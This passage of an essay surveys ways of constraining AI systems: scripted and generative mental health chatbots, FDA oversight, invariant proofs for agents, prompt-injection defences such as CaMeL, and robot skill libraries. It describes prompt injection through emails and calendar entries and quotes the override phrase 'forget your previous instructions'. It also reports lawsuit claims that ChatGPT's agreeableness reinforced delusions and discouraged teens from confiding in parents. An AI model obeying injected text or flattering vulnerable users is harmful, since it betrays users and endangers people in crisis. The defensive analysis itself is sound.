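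In *Ontologies in Design*, Haghighi, Landay and colleagues (2025) make a general version of this criticism, arguing that AI systems carry their makers' assumptions about what exists and that these assumptions limit what users think of asking for. They quote an early principle from AI research, that for a system "what exists is that which can be represented". In their main example, they asked GPT-4o for a picture of a tree, and it drew a single trunk with symmetrical branches and no visible roots. When they added that the person asking was from Iran, the style changed but the roots were still missing. A botanist might instead think of a tree as part of a network, because its roots exchange water, carbon and nitrogen with fungi and other trees.

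Roblox's Body-1 template would make the tree one piece. A custom list could add "roots", but it would still describe the tree as a set of separate, rigid parts. The exchange with the fungi isn't a part, so a developer would have to write it as a behaviour. This doesn't matter for most games, but the exchange might be the most interesting thing to include in a game about forests.

GPT-4o had no list of parts to follow, so the tree also shows that a model's output can contain assumptions even without such a list. Haghighi and colleagues present their exercises as a thought experiment, not a measurement, and the chatbots they tested are old. Still, CubePart has similar assumptions built into its training data. GPT-5 grouped a rim, a tyre and a hub as one wheel, which suits a driving game but not a game about changing tyres. A developer can ask CubePart for a separate tyre, but the model may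 have seen few examples of one. Anyone can see from Car-5's five part names that the car has no doors, but it is much harder to find out which assumptions shaped GPT-5's labels for two million parts.

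## Mental health chatbots with pre-written replies

A Roblox player who gets a car with a loose wheel can ask for another, but a bad reply to someone with depression may do harm before anybody notices. Woebot, one of the first therapy chatbots, reduced that risk by sending only replies that clinicians had written beforehand. Its users could still type whatever they liked, so the software had to match each message to something the clinicians had foreseen.

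### How Woebot chose a reply

Woebot started on Facebook Messenger in 2017, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025), and later became a phone app. It taught techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), in which people learn to notice and question the thoughts that make them feel worse. *App-based conversational agents for tinnitus distress and mental health* describes sessions of 5 to 10 minutes that usually began with a question about the user's mood. The rest of the conversation followed a branching script, and at each branch the software classified the user's message and picked the next reply.

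*Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) describes a cut-down version of the Woebot chatbot that its maker, Woebot Health, used for research. If the user was in a good mood, Woebot asked for three things they were grateful for. If the user was in a bad mood, it asked about the problem, described it back to them and checked that it had understood. It then opened an exercise called Thought Challenger, in which the user wrote down a negative thought, identified the error in it and came up with a fairer one.

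If a user writes, "I have an exam on Friday and I'm going to fail," the software classifies the message as a worry about studying and sends the reply for that category, perhaps "It sounds like your studies are worrying you. Is that right?" If the user agrees, Thought Challenger can point out that "I'm going to fail" is a prediction, not a fact. Whatever the user types, Woebot can't recommend a drug or agree that life is hopeless, because no clinician wrote such a reply.

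If a user writes "Great, I've just lost my job" and the software takes "great" literally, Woebot will ask for three things the user is grateful for. A clinician approved that question for somebody in a good mood.

Some problems have no suitable path. A tenant who writes "I'm going to lose my home" may well be right, but the software could classify the message correctly and still have only Thought Challenger to offer, which looks for an error in the thought. Clinicians could write a path for housing problems, but they would have to do the same for debt, bereavement and every other problem users raised.

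When the chatbot asks "Is that right?", the user can say no, which reveals some of these failures. The question doesn't help when the software fails to detect a sign that someone is in danger. The conversation then continues as usual, and neither the user nor the company gets a warning.

### A generative version on the same paths

In October 2023, Woebot Health recruited 160 adults in the United States for a two-week trial and randomly gave 81 of them a generative version of its chatbot and 79 the pre-written version. The generative version kept the fixed conversation paths, with the same exercises in the same order, but language models from OpenAI wrote the replies.

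Each message in the generative version went through several checks:

1. A classifier looked for a clear intention to harm oneself or others, or a recent act of that kind. If it found one, the message never reached the language model, and Woebot offered a list of helplines.
2. A second classifier looked for messages that were off topic, such as "forget your previous instructions", and steered the user back to the exercise.
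3. The prompt told the model not to diagnose, give medical advice, use offensive language or answer unrelated questions.
4. Software checked the reply's format and searched it for banned words. A filter from Microsoft, which hosted the models, screened both the prompt and the reply for harmful content.

Before the trial, testers played 42 invented characters and saw no violations. Afterwards, two members of the study team read each of the 2,207 generated replies and found none that broke the rules on advice, diagnosis, offensive language or unrelated questions. The company recorded no serious adverse events and attributed no adverse events to either version.

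Four replies passed the review but were still undesirable. Three were in Spanish, after a user had written in Spanish. The fourth went to someone who had written only that they were hungover. The model replied that this "can mean having a good time and creating memories". The reply was valid under the company's rules because it contained no diagnosis or medical advice, but it was a poor response to someone who might have had a drinking problem.

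| Measure | Generative | Pre-written |
|---|---|---|
| Problems that users said the chatbot had understood | 286 of 292 (98%) | 178 of 258 (69%) |
| Satisfaction at the end (scale of 8 to 32) | 23.5 | 24.0 |
| Bond with the chatbot at the end (scale of 1 to 5) | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Days of use | 10 | 9 |
| Sessions | 10.7 | 12.7 |
| Conversational exchanges | 267 | 342 |

The gap in understanding is too large to be due to chance, even in a small trial. Users reported that the pre-written version got almost a third of their problems wrong. This figure doesn't separate cases where the software misread the message from cases where the script had no category for the problem.

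The measure also favours a system that can paraphrase. In the paper's example, a user said the day had been stressful and they were depressed. The generative version answered that the stress seemed to have left them feeling down, and the user replied "pretty much". That counted as a success, although the chatbot had added almost nothing. The pre-written version had to pick a category, which is easier to get wrong than a paraphrase.

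Better understanding did not make people more satisfied or more attached to the chatbot. Users of the generative version also had fewer sessions and exchanges. Campellone and colleagues suggest that this version may have been more efficient, but people may equally have had less reason to continue. About two thirds of the generative group correctly guessed which version they had, compared with one third of the other group. If those were the only two options, about two thirds of each group thought they had the generative version, so people could not tell the two apart.

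### How much a small trial can rule out

Finding no violations in 2,207 replies does not establish that the rate is zero. If a share r of all replies breaks a rule, and replies are independent, the probability of seeing no violations in n replies is

(1 − r)ⁿ.

With n = 2,207, this falls to 5% when r is about 0.14%, or one reply in 740. The trial therefore can't exclude a rate just below that, at which a service sending 100,000 replies a day would break a rule about 136 times a day. The same calculation for serious harm to the 81 users gives an upper limit of about one user in 28. The company also excluded anyone who had attempted suicide in the past year or was planning to, so the trial provides little evidence about the people for whom a bad reply would be most dangerous.

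Woebot Health needed such a calculation for the classifier that both versions used to check for danger, but not for the wording of its pre-written replies, because its staff could read all of them before release.

Campellone and colleagues acknowledge that the trial was too small to establish differences between the groups, and they did not report whether anyone's depression or anxiety improved. They worked for the company. The models were already old at the time, so the results are a poor guide to how well a 2026 language model would understand people or follow the rules.

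### Therabot and the effect on symptoms

Some evidence already suggested that a scripted chatbot could reduce symptoms. *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression*, the report of the first Woebot trial, found that students' depression fell over two weeks and that most of them used the chatbot nearly every day. The comparison group received only written information. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* puts the effect on depression at d ≈ 0.44 and reports no significant difference in anxiety. Here d is the difference between the two groups divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores vary.

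Researchers at Dartmouth College tested Therabot, a much more open system. A language model wrote its replies without a script, and users could start conversations themselves. The researchers had fine-tuned the model on mental health dialogues that experts had selected. The Mental Elf, a site that appraises mental health research, reports that development took over 100,000 hours of human work.

In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau recruited 210 adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. Participants had symptoms of major depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. Therabot prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four.

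The Therabot group improved more on all three conditions. The Dartmouth team reported effects of up to d = 0.90 for depression, 0.84 for anxiety and 0.82 for eating disorder symptoms. If improvements follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.90 means that the average Therabot user improved more than about 82% of the waiting-list group. The corresponding figure for Woebot's effect of 0.44 is 67%. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), participants also said they could trust and communicate with Therabot about as well as with a mental health professional.

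These numbers don't show that open chatbots work twice as well as scripted ones, because the Woebot trial was shorter, involved students, and gave its comparison group something to read. People on a waiting list know they are getting nothing yet, and some may put off looking for other help. Part of Therabot's effect could also come from daily attention, which a scripted chatbot can provide too. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* describes the Therabot trial as important early evidence but recommends larger ones that compare such chatbots with another active treatment.

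During the trial, staff read Therabot's messages and could contact participants if a reply was inappropriate or someone seemed to be at risk. They read the messages after Therabot had sent them, whereas Woebot's clinicians settled the wording before any user saw it. The trial therefore tested Therabot with staff monitoring it, and a company that released it without that monitoring could not rely on the trial's safety record.

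The two 2025 papers leave open the main question of whether generated or pre-written replies do more to reduce symptoms. Woebot Health compared the two kinds of reply but did not report symptoms, and the Dartmouth team measured symptoms without a scripted chatbot for comparison.

### Why Woebot closed

In April 2025, Woebot Health emailed its users that its app would close on 30 June. The company's founder, Alison Darcy, told the health news site STAT that it was closing the app because marketing authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, was costly and difficult to get. This had been a problem even before the company began working out how to add generative AI. She also thought AI was moving faster than the FDA could regulate it (Aguilar, *Why a pioneering therapy chatbot shut down*, 2025).

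Software with a narrow purpose could get FDA authorisation. FDA (2025) slides list several digital treatments the agency had already authorised, including Somryst for chronic insomnia, Rejoyn for symptoms of major depression in people taking antidepressants, and MamaLift Plus for postpartum depression. In 2021, the FDA had given Woebot Health's own product for postpartum depression a "breakthrough" designation, which is meant to speed up review but doesn't permit sales.

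Darcy blamed Woebot's closure on the cost of proving that the product worked, not on the narrowness of its script, so the closure is weak evidence against pre-written replies. But scripted programs do have trouble keeping users. *It happened to be the perfect thing* describes low engagement as a persistent problem for digital mental health tools, and notes that trials have found only small effects. Near-daily use in a two-week study doesn't show how many people would still open the app after six months. Users of the generative version were active for only one more day on average, which doesn't show that it solves the engagement problem.

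The start-up Yara AI also shut down its open chatbot, which it had tried to train with the help of mental health experts. Behavioral Health Business' *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down, Citing Safety Concerns* (2025) quotes Yara AI's co-founder, Joe Braidwood, as saying that AI becomes "dangerous", not just inadequate, when someone in crisis contacts it.

### The lawsuits over ChatGPT

Many people now discuss their mental health with general-purpose chatbots, which can respond to problems as different as eviction and exam stress but can also produce replies that no clinician would have approved. On 14 October 2026, eight US states sued OpenAI in state court, accusing it of breaking consumer protection laws. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Iowa alleges ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people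 to hurt others or kill themselves. Arizona alleges that it sometimes discourages teenagers from telling their parents or friends what they have told it.

According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states argue that this happens because OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and ChatGPT then reinforces their delusions. If so, the quality that makes an open chatbot feel understanding can also make it harmful. CBT, by contrast, often requires a therapist to question what the person believes, and Woebot's script made that step compulsory.

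No court has yet ruled on these allegations. OpenAI says that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. In August 2026, it introduced a version for teenagers with stronger safeguards and parental controls. It also says that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skills or productivity. Even if that is true, the complaint is about the rest. But we can't tell from lawsuits, which focus on the worst conversations, how common those conversations are or how often the chatbot helped somebody who would otherwise have talked to no one.

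### What regulators ask of generative products

Whether the FDA regulates software depends largely on what its maker intends it to do. FDA (2025) slides give three examples. An app with daily motivational tips is not a medical device. An app that offers a "Skill of the Day" to people diagnosed with anxiety may be one, but the agency doesn't intend to enforce its rules against it. An app that provides computerised therapy for a psychiatric disorder needs FDA oversight. How freely the software composes its replies does not determine whether it is regulated, so a company that offers a carefully scripted treatment for depression can face stricter requirements than one that offers a general chatbot and makes no medical claims.

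In November 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee about a hypothetical generative therapist. A doctor would prescribe it to adults with major depression who were not in therapy, and they would use it alone at home. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records what the committee wanted:

- **Before use:** a health professional should examine the patient for other causes of the symptoms, such as substance use, and agree a plan in case they get worse.
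- **Evidence:** trials should include realistic patients and count missed warning signs as well as harmful events. The committee doubted that waiting lists were a suitable comparison, which is a difficulty for the Therabot results.
- **During use:** the product should make clear that it isn't a human therapist, and developers could add a button that connects the user to further support with one tap. The prescriber should be able to see how the patient is using it.
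- **After release:** the maker should keep collecting data and make sure that the product does not drift away from its intended purpose.

The committee was more comfortable with treating mild symptoms than moderate or severe depression. It became more cautious when the FDA suggested selling the product without a prescription and letting it make diagnoses. Members then wanted long, high-quality trials by independent investigators, and thought it might be necessary to show that the product worked as well alone as with human involvement. For children and teenagers, they wanted a separate design for each age group. The committee's advice does not bind manufacturers.

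The FDA has not yet turned the advice into rules. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper (FDA, 2026) on generative AI in medical devices of all kinds and asked for comments on how to assess their risks and monitor them after release. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency had received hundreds of comments by early November and still had to develop its policy. In *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*, a page from an app maker, Moen (2026) counted 1,614 AI-enabled devices on the agency's list in September, none of which was a generative product for a mental health condition.

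Several states moved faster and passed laws on AI "therapy" apps in 2025, but developers, policymakers and mental health advocates all found the resulting patchwork of laws inadequate (Shastri, 2025, *People are talking to this AI startup's cartoon panda*).

Some patients can already use generative therapy through an FDA pilot called TEMPO, which lets selected companies offer products without first getting FDA authorisation while they collect data. The companies must share the data with the FDA and then apply for authorisation, according to Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2*. MedTech Dive reports that the agency admitted two mental health companies, Limbic and SonderMind, to the pilot. SonderMind's app is for use alongside therapy or medication, and is not intended for people with suicidal thoughts, mania, psychosis or post-traumatic stress disorder.

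Limbic's service delivers CBT through an AI voice agent in 20-minute phone calls. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*, a clinician remains responsible for each patient, reviews progress and the content of sessions, receives safety alerts in real time and can take over. Limbic expects this to let each clinician support many more patients. For that to work, clinicians can't follow every call, so the alerts have to catch the dangerous ones. Woebot's classifier had the same task, but when it missed a warning sign, the user still got a reply written by a clinician, whereas Limbic's agent may say something no clinician has written.

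## Agents confined to approved actions, and what can be proved about them

Woebot Health's staff could read every chatbot reply before release, so they could vouch for the wording. Reading a list of approved actions gives less assurance about an agent that pays refunds or changes records, because actions that are harmless individually can be harmful in sequence. But if developers define each action precisely enough, they can prove that no sequence will break a given rule, whatever the model outputs.

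### A refund limit that covers every sequence

Such a proof requires knowing each action's type (the values it accepts), preconditions (what must be true before the software will carry it out) and effects (how it changes the state, which is everything the software keeps on record).

Suppose an online shop's agent can pay refunds of up to 50 euros each. The refund action takes an order number and an amount a, its precondition is a ≤ 50, and its effect is to pay the customer that amount. The agent can still pay out 2,000 euros in 40 valid refunds, because the limit applies to each refund and not to the total.

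The shop therefore records the day's total, T, and adds the precondition T + a ≤ 500. Paying a refund changes T to T + a. Two steps prove that the total never passes 500:

1. At the start of the day T is 0, so the rule holds.
2. If the rule holds before a refund, it also holds afterwards, because the software pays only when T + a ≤ 500. No other action increases T.

The rule therefore holds after any number of refunds. The agent can pay ten refunds of 50 euros, and the software will refuse the eleventh. Computer scientists call a rule like this an invariant, meaning that it is true in every state the system can reach.

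Unlike exhaustive testing of the heating assistant, this proof covers sequences of any length, and the developer has to check each kind of action only once. The proof also doesn't depend on how the model behaves, so it still holds if the shop replaces the model or a customer tricks it.

A proof that the agent never refunds more than 500 euros a day does not show that the refunds are correct. The agent could pay all 500 euros to people who returned nothing, and honest customers would have to wait until the next day. An agent that refused every refund would also satisfy the rule.

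### Two agents with one budget

The proof assumes that refunds happen one at a time. If T is 460 and two agents each propose a refund of 40 euros at the same moment, both may read 460, find that the refund fits, and pay. The total is then 540. Database researchers call this write skew. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) illustrates it with a $100,000 budget from which one agent may spend $45,000 and another $60,000.

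Sterling's remedy is a design called Agentic Redux, in which agents can only propose changes. A "meta-agent", which is ordinary software and not a language model, decides on the proposals one by one:

1. The system selects an agent and shows it the part of the state that its role requires.
2. The agent, which may consult a language model, proposes an action.
3. The meta-agent works out what state the action would produce and checks that state against every invariant.
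4. If all the invariants hold, the meta-agent makes the change. If one fails, it rejects the proposal or refers it to a person.
5. It adds one entry to a permanent log, including the invariant that failed, if any.

Formally, an agent with role r is a function

αᵣ : Slice(r) × Ω → Action(r),

where Slice(r) is the part of the state that the role can see and Action(r) is the set of actions it may propose. Ω contains every possible sequence of outside input, including the model's answers, the results of tools and the order in which agents act. Given the same slice and the same outside input, an agent must always propose the same action. Language models are less predictable than that, but Sterling counts their answers as part of the outside input. A theorem that holds for every sequence in Ω therefore holds whatever the model answers, even if it has invented a fact or followed a malicious instruction.

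Sterling proves three theorems about the design:

- Invariant preservation: if the starting state satisfies the invariants, so does every state the system can reach.
- Audit log integrity: each decision adds exactly one accurate entry to the log, and nothing changes or removes it later.
- Type safety: a well-formed program never gets stuck, except where an agent or another component fails to return an answer.

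The first theorem uses the same two-step argument as the refund limit. Only one operation can change the state, and it runs only after every invariant check has passed. A language model wrote about 90% of the appendix of proofs, and Sterling caught errors in earlier versions of some proofs. This argument, however, is short enough to check by hand.

### From the recorded state to the real one

The invariants apply to the state the software records, which may differ from what happened. If a programming error leaves T at 0 after each refund, every check will pass while the shop loses money. Sterling writes that, as long as the invariants capture the real policies, the other components "can be evil, not just dumb". That is true of the recorded total, but the shop's bank balance also depends on the code that records refunds.

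In an extended version of the design, the meta-agent refers some proposals to a human supervisor, and all other activity stops until the supervisor decides. The supervisor can approve a change that violates an invariant, so the first theorem holds only if the supervisor approves no such change. The log records which invariants each approval violated.

Sterling provides working code for two uses. One checks whether AHCCCS, a health programme in Arizona, will pay for a patient's drug tests. The programme covers three detailed tests in a 90-day period for a patient who has had no positive result for over 90 days. Suppose such a patient has a negative detailed test on 23 March. On 26 March a simpler test detects opioids, and the clinic orders a detailed test to confirm the result. The programme will not pay for it, because the positive result has moved him into a group allowed only one detailed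 test every seven days. A billing agent with out-of-date information would count it as the second of his three tests and approve it. The meta-agent has access to both the test results and the bills, so it can reject the claim.

The aim was to tell people with complete accuracy whether the programme would cover a test. The theorem can't establish that accuracy, which depends on whether the invariants match the regulations. Sterling's case rests on the proofs and the code, not on a trial with real claims.

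### Rules that nobody wrote

The main objection to these guarantees is that they cover only what the ontology describes. If the shop later lets its agent issue vouchers, which don't change T, the proof is still valid and refunds still stop at 500 euros, but the agent can give away any amount in vouchers. Sterling accepts this limit and says that if an invariant doesn't match the real policy, the system will enforce it anyway and misbehave.

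The usual reply is that people can at least inspect the rules for gaps. Anyone who reads the shop's rules can see that none of them mentions vouchers, but nobody can read a model's parameters to find out how much it might give away. Once somebody notices the gap, the shop can require that refunds and vouchers together stay within 500 euros, and the theorem covers the new rule without a new proof.

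Sterling's other system, which manages the disclosure of software security flaws, has nine invariants. One limits how many reports a single maintainer can receive in a given period. Sterling suggests looking for missing invariants by following a flaw through every stage up to publication and asking at each stage which changes should be impossible and whether an invariant prevents them.

Reviewing the rules works best when the list is short and the reviewer knows the subject. A page can hold nine rules but not a terminology the size of SNOMED CT, and a missing rule is harder to notice than a wrong one. In Sterling's method, a human expert writes the ontology and a language model derives the agents' roles and the invariants from it, so the reviewer also has to check the model's work.

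### Tools generated from a chemistry ontology

Even when every record obeys the ontology, many can be wrong or missing. Zhou, Butler and colleagues measured how often this happened in a system that enters data from chemistry papers into a knowledge graph (*Ontology-to-tools compilation for executable semantic constraint enforcement in LLM agents*, 2026). GPT-5 read the ontology and wrote tools that create records and links and check them against the ontology's rules. Other models then read the papers and could add data only through these tools. When one paper gave a temperature as "120 C", the tool rejected the unit and listed "degree Celsius" and "kelvin" as the permitted values, and the agent tried again with "degree Celsius".

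The test used 30 papers on making metal-organic polyhedra, cage-like molecules built from metal nodes and organic linkers. The researchers annotated four kinds of information by hand. In the table, precision is the share of the system's entries that matched these annotations, and recall is the share of annotated items that the system found.

| Information | Annotated items | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
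| Building units of the molecule | 164 | 76.2% | 78.0% |
| Characterisation of the product | 926 | 86.8% | 72.2% |
| Steps in the synthesis | 4,940 | 83.1% | 85.5% |
| Chemicals used | 675 | 100% | 58.2% |
| All four | 6,705 | 84.4% | 80.8% |

The system recorded 393 chemicals, all correctly, but missed another 282. In one paper it missed 25 out of 32. Zhou and colleagues suggest that it often left out uncertain mentions, especially where papers wrote names inconsistently. Someone who searched the database for every synthesis using a particular solvent would have no sign that some were missing.

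The ontology's checks probably didn't cause most of these omissions. When the researchers switched off the checks and their error messages, the combined F-score for chemicals fell only slightly, from 0.736 to 0.724. For the synthesis steps it fell from 0.843 to 0.572, mainly because the system recorded fewer complete steps. The error messages had shown the agent what was missing, so in this case enforcing the restriction made the output more complete.

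It was less effective at keeping out wrong entries. Across the four kinds of information, 999 entries passed the tools' checks but did not match the annotations. Checking a temperature's unit doesn't show whether the chemists heated the mixture to 120 degrees or 130.

The study covers one ontology and one type of paper, and it used two old models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, to read the papers and enter the data. Zhou and colleagues also did not compare their tools with a model that writes the records freely, so the results don't show how much the whole approach gains or loses.

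### Keeping hidden instructions away from the choice of action

The shop's daily limit caps what a tricked agent can pay out, but it doesn't prevent the agent from being tricked. Agents often read text written by strangers, such as emails and web pages. If that text contains instructions, the model may follow them as though they came from the user. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

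*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action. In the paper's strictest design, the action selector, the model translates a request into one or more predefined actions and never receives the results. A shop's chatbot might send customers a link to their last order or to the page for changing their password. Instructions hidden in the order have no effect on the model, because it never reads the order.

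This security limits the requests an agent can handle. One version of a furniture shop's chatbot accepts only requests that resemble those on an approved list, so it blocks reasonable requests that the developers didn't think of. The model also can't use what it finds. If someone asks a file assistant to collect all their tax-related PDFs, an action selector can't open the files to see which ones concern tax, so whoever writes the predefined commands has to work out how to identify them.

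The other five designs let a model process untrusted text, or limit how long the user's own words can influence it:

| Design | How it works | What a hidden instruction can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading any data | Change the content of an action, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Distort the answer about its own document |
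| Dual model | One model plans without seeing the data; another reads the data but has no tools | Distort the values that the second model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program before reading any data | Distort the values that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the first step, such as a database query |

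With the map-reduce design, the file assistant can search properly again. A separate model reads each PDF and reports only whether it concerns tax. A malicious file might end up in the wrong folder, but it can't affect the other files. This works because the task divides into one small question per file. An agent that answers questions from a database loses more under "plan, then execute", because it can no longer decide after seeing a result that it needs another query.

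Beurer-Kellner and colleagues analysed ten applications in this way. Their judgements about usefulness are plausible, but they did not measure how many tasks each design would fail to complete.

### What CaMeL gives up for its guarantee

Debenedetti and colleagues turned the program-writing design into a framework called CaMeL in 2025. One model sees the user's request but no untrusted data, and writes a Python program. A second model, which has no tools, processes any untrusted text. If the user asks the agent to send today's schedule to their boss, the program reads the calendar, has the second model format the entries, and emails the result to the boss. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry can't make the agent send a second email, because the program was already written and sends only one.

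The instruction could still alter the data the program uses. CaMeL therefore tracks where each value came from and checks the developer's policies before every tool call. For example, a policy can block an email that contains private data if the recipient isn't authorised to read it (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*).

CaMeL seems to lose little task success in exchange for this protection. On AgentDojo, a test of agents under attack, Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the loss as "comparatively modest". *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) calls task performance "comparable" and reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks.

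How much this restriction limits an agent probably depends on the task. Untrusted data can determine which branch of the program runs, but it can't add steps. So a request such as "read my landlord's email and do whatever it asks" is hard to satisfy, because the user wants the email to determine the actions.

The guarantee also covers only one agent at a time. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that a system of several agents can fail even when CaMeL protects each one. If one agent includes untrusted text in a request to another, the second treats the whole request as a trusted instruction. Their extension, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data separately, and the receiving agent plans from the instructions alone.

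On a version of AgentDojo for several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The drop from 0.2% to 0.0% matters more than its size suggests, because the test included only a limited set of attacks, and a real attacker who knew about the weakness would target it. Multi-CaMeL also reduced task success, but by less for more capable models and only modestly for the strongest. These results don't show that better models can do without the restriction.

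### Control, expressiveness and ease of building

In *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs*, Wei (2026) hypothesises that a system strong in control, expressiveness or ease of building has to give up some of the other two. The hypothesis draws on a survey of 70 open-source agent projects, which Wei grouped and rated by judgement, without running experiments.

| How the system runs | Share of projects | Expressiveness | Control | Ease of building |
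|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent loop: a model chooses each next step | 60% | Low | Low | High |
| Outside events trigger each step | 15% | Low | Medium | High |
| State machine: fixed stages, with fixed moves between them | 10% | Medium | High | Medium |
| Graph of steps and their dependencies | 5% | High | Low | Low |
| Mixture | 10% | Medium | Medium | Medium |

No group rates "high" in more than one column, which fits the proposal. But state machines rate above agent loops for both control and expressiveness, so more control doesn't always mean less expressiveness. Some of the evidence is thin. Wei saw agents get stuck in repeated failures in three of four graph projects and in none of seven state machines, but acknowledges that another reviewer might classify the projects differently.

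Wei also defines expressiveness more narrowly than most users would, as whether a system can run several steps at once or set up alternatives in case one fails. An agent loop therefore rates "low" even if its model can write and run any program, which may let it do more for its user than any of the other systems.

The chemistry tools don't fit a strict trade-off either, since their checks increased control and led to more complete records of the synthesis steps. Wei outlines an experiment that would compare seven versions of an agent to separate the effects of planning, the graph and limits on retrying after an error. The experiment would use Graph Harness, a design in which the agent can change its plan only by issuing a new version, but Wei left building the system and running the experiment to later work.

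## Robots that choose from a library of skills

Software can check a refund against a recorded total, but a robot has no such record of the room it works in, so it has to estimate from camera images whether it can reach a cup. In 2022, researchers at Google combined two models in a kitchen robot to address this. A language model chose from a fixed library of skills, and a second model estimated whether each skill would work at that moment. By 2026, language models could control robot arms without such a library, although people still had to define much of the system around the models.

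### How SayCan chose a skill

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, called their system SayCan. Each skill in its library is a short routine, such as picking up a sponge, with a text label ℓ. Given an instruction i and the robot's current situation s, the robot carries out the skill with the highest product

p(ℓ | i) × p(success | s, ℓ).

The first factor is the language model's probability that the label is a sensible next step. The second is the estimated chance that the skill will succeed from where the robot is now. For picking things up, this estimate came from a model trained by trial and error in simulation. For moving around the room, it came from a formula based on distance. The researchers assumed that putting something down would always work.

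Suppose someone says "I spilled my drink, can you help?" when there is no sponge in view. The numbers might look like this:

| Skill | Sensible next step | Chance of success now | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Find a sponge | 0.3 | 0.9 | **0.27** |
| Go to the trash can | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

Because SayCan multiplies the language model's score for each skill by that skill's chance of success, the robot looks for a sponge first instead of reaching for one that isn't there, as it would if it used the language model's score alone. SayCan then adds "find a sponge" to the steps already taken and repeats the calculation. With the sponge now in front of the robot, the chance of picking it up might be 0.8, so SayCan chooses that skill next.

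The process ends when "done" gets the highest score. "Done" has a fixed success estimate of 0.1, so the robot also stops when nothing on the list looks feasible. This works as a rough "none of these" option, but the user can't tell whether the robot has finished or given up.

### What the library could and could not do

The researchers proposed 551 skills involving 17 objects, but used only three kinds in their main tests: picking up an object, going somewhere and putting an object down. They left out the others because the robot performed them too unreliably or because longer tasks rarely require them. Training the robot to handle objects still took 68,000 demonstrations, which people recorded over 11 months by steering ten robots by remote control.

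The tests covered 101 instructions, from "let go of the coke can" to requests that needed more than ten steps. An attempt counted as a success if at least two of three people judged it successful.

| Place | Chose a correct sequence of skills | Carried out the request |
|---|---|---|
| Practice kitchen | 84% | 74% |
| Real office kitchen | 81% | 60% |

Both models contributed to these results. Without the success estimates, the share of correct plans in the practice kitchen fell from 84% to 67%. With a smaller language model, the share of requests the robot carried out there fell from 74% to 61%.

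A better language model could choose more wisely from the list of skills but could not add to it. In response to a spill, the robot found a sponge, picked it up and brought it to the user, who had to do the wiping because the robot had no skill for it. The library also lacked skills for drawers at first. After Ahn and colleagues added them, the system planned all 21 drawer requests correctly but completed only a third, mainly because the robot didn't open the drawer wide enough or close it fully. The researchers concluded that the system was limited mainly by the range and quality of its skills.

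### Writing a program instead of choosing a skill

A robot that chooses from a library of skills can't move a drinks can "a bit to the right" unless somebody has written a skill for it. In *Code as Policies*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022) had a language model write a short program instead. The program closes the gripper on the can, reads the gripper's position, adds 0.1 to one coordinate, moves there and lets go. A program can also repeat a step until something changes, such as moving a block 5 cm at a time until it is no longer to the left of a bowl. The heating assistant's two-degree rule is a request of the same kind.

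People still had to write the functions that the programs used, such as one that finds an object and one that moves the gripper, and worked examples for the prompt. Before each program ran, software checked that the program didn't import other code or use certain risky commands. This check helped keep the program within the supplied functions but did not test whether a movement was safe.

Liang and colleagues compared the methods on simulated tasks with coloured blocks and bowls. On unfamiliar tasks with several steps, the programs succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 64% for a language model that planned in words. The programs also completed 62% of unfamiliar tasks that depended on exact positions, such as placing blocks in a diagonal line, which the planner could not attempt. A system trained on 30,000 demonstrations did better than the programs on position tasks it had seen before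 (97% compared with 89%) but failed almost completely on new ones.

The supplied functions now limited what the system could do. None could recognise a "bumpy" path, so a user couldn't ask for a smoother one. The system also assumed that every instruction was feasible, so it had no way to refuse one.

### Models that output movements

A vision-language-action model removes the program as well, using a neural network to turn camera images and an instruction directly into the robot's movements. Nobody has to name or program the behaviours, but people usually have to demonstrate them, often again for each new task or robot.

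*When the World Is the Test Suite*, a survey by Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), collects comparisons of these models with systems that write programs. The trained models tend to do better on tasks like those in their demonstrations. On eight tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark that includes putting a coffee pot on a stove, a model called OpenVLA averaged 65.0% after training on demonstrations, while Code as Policies averaged 14.8%.

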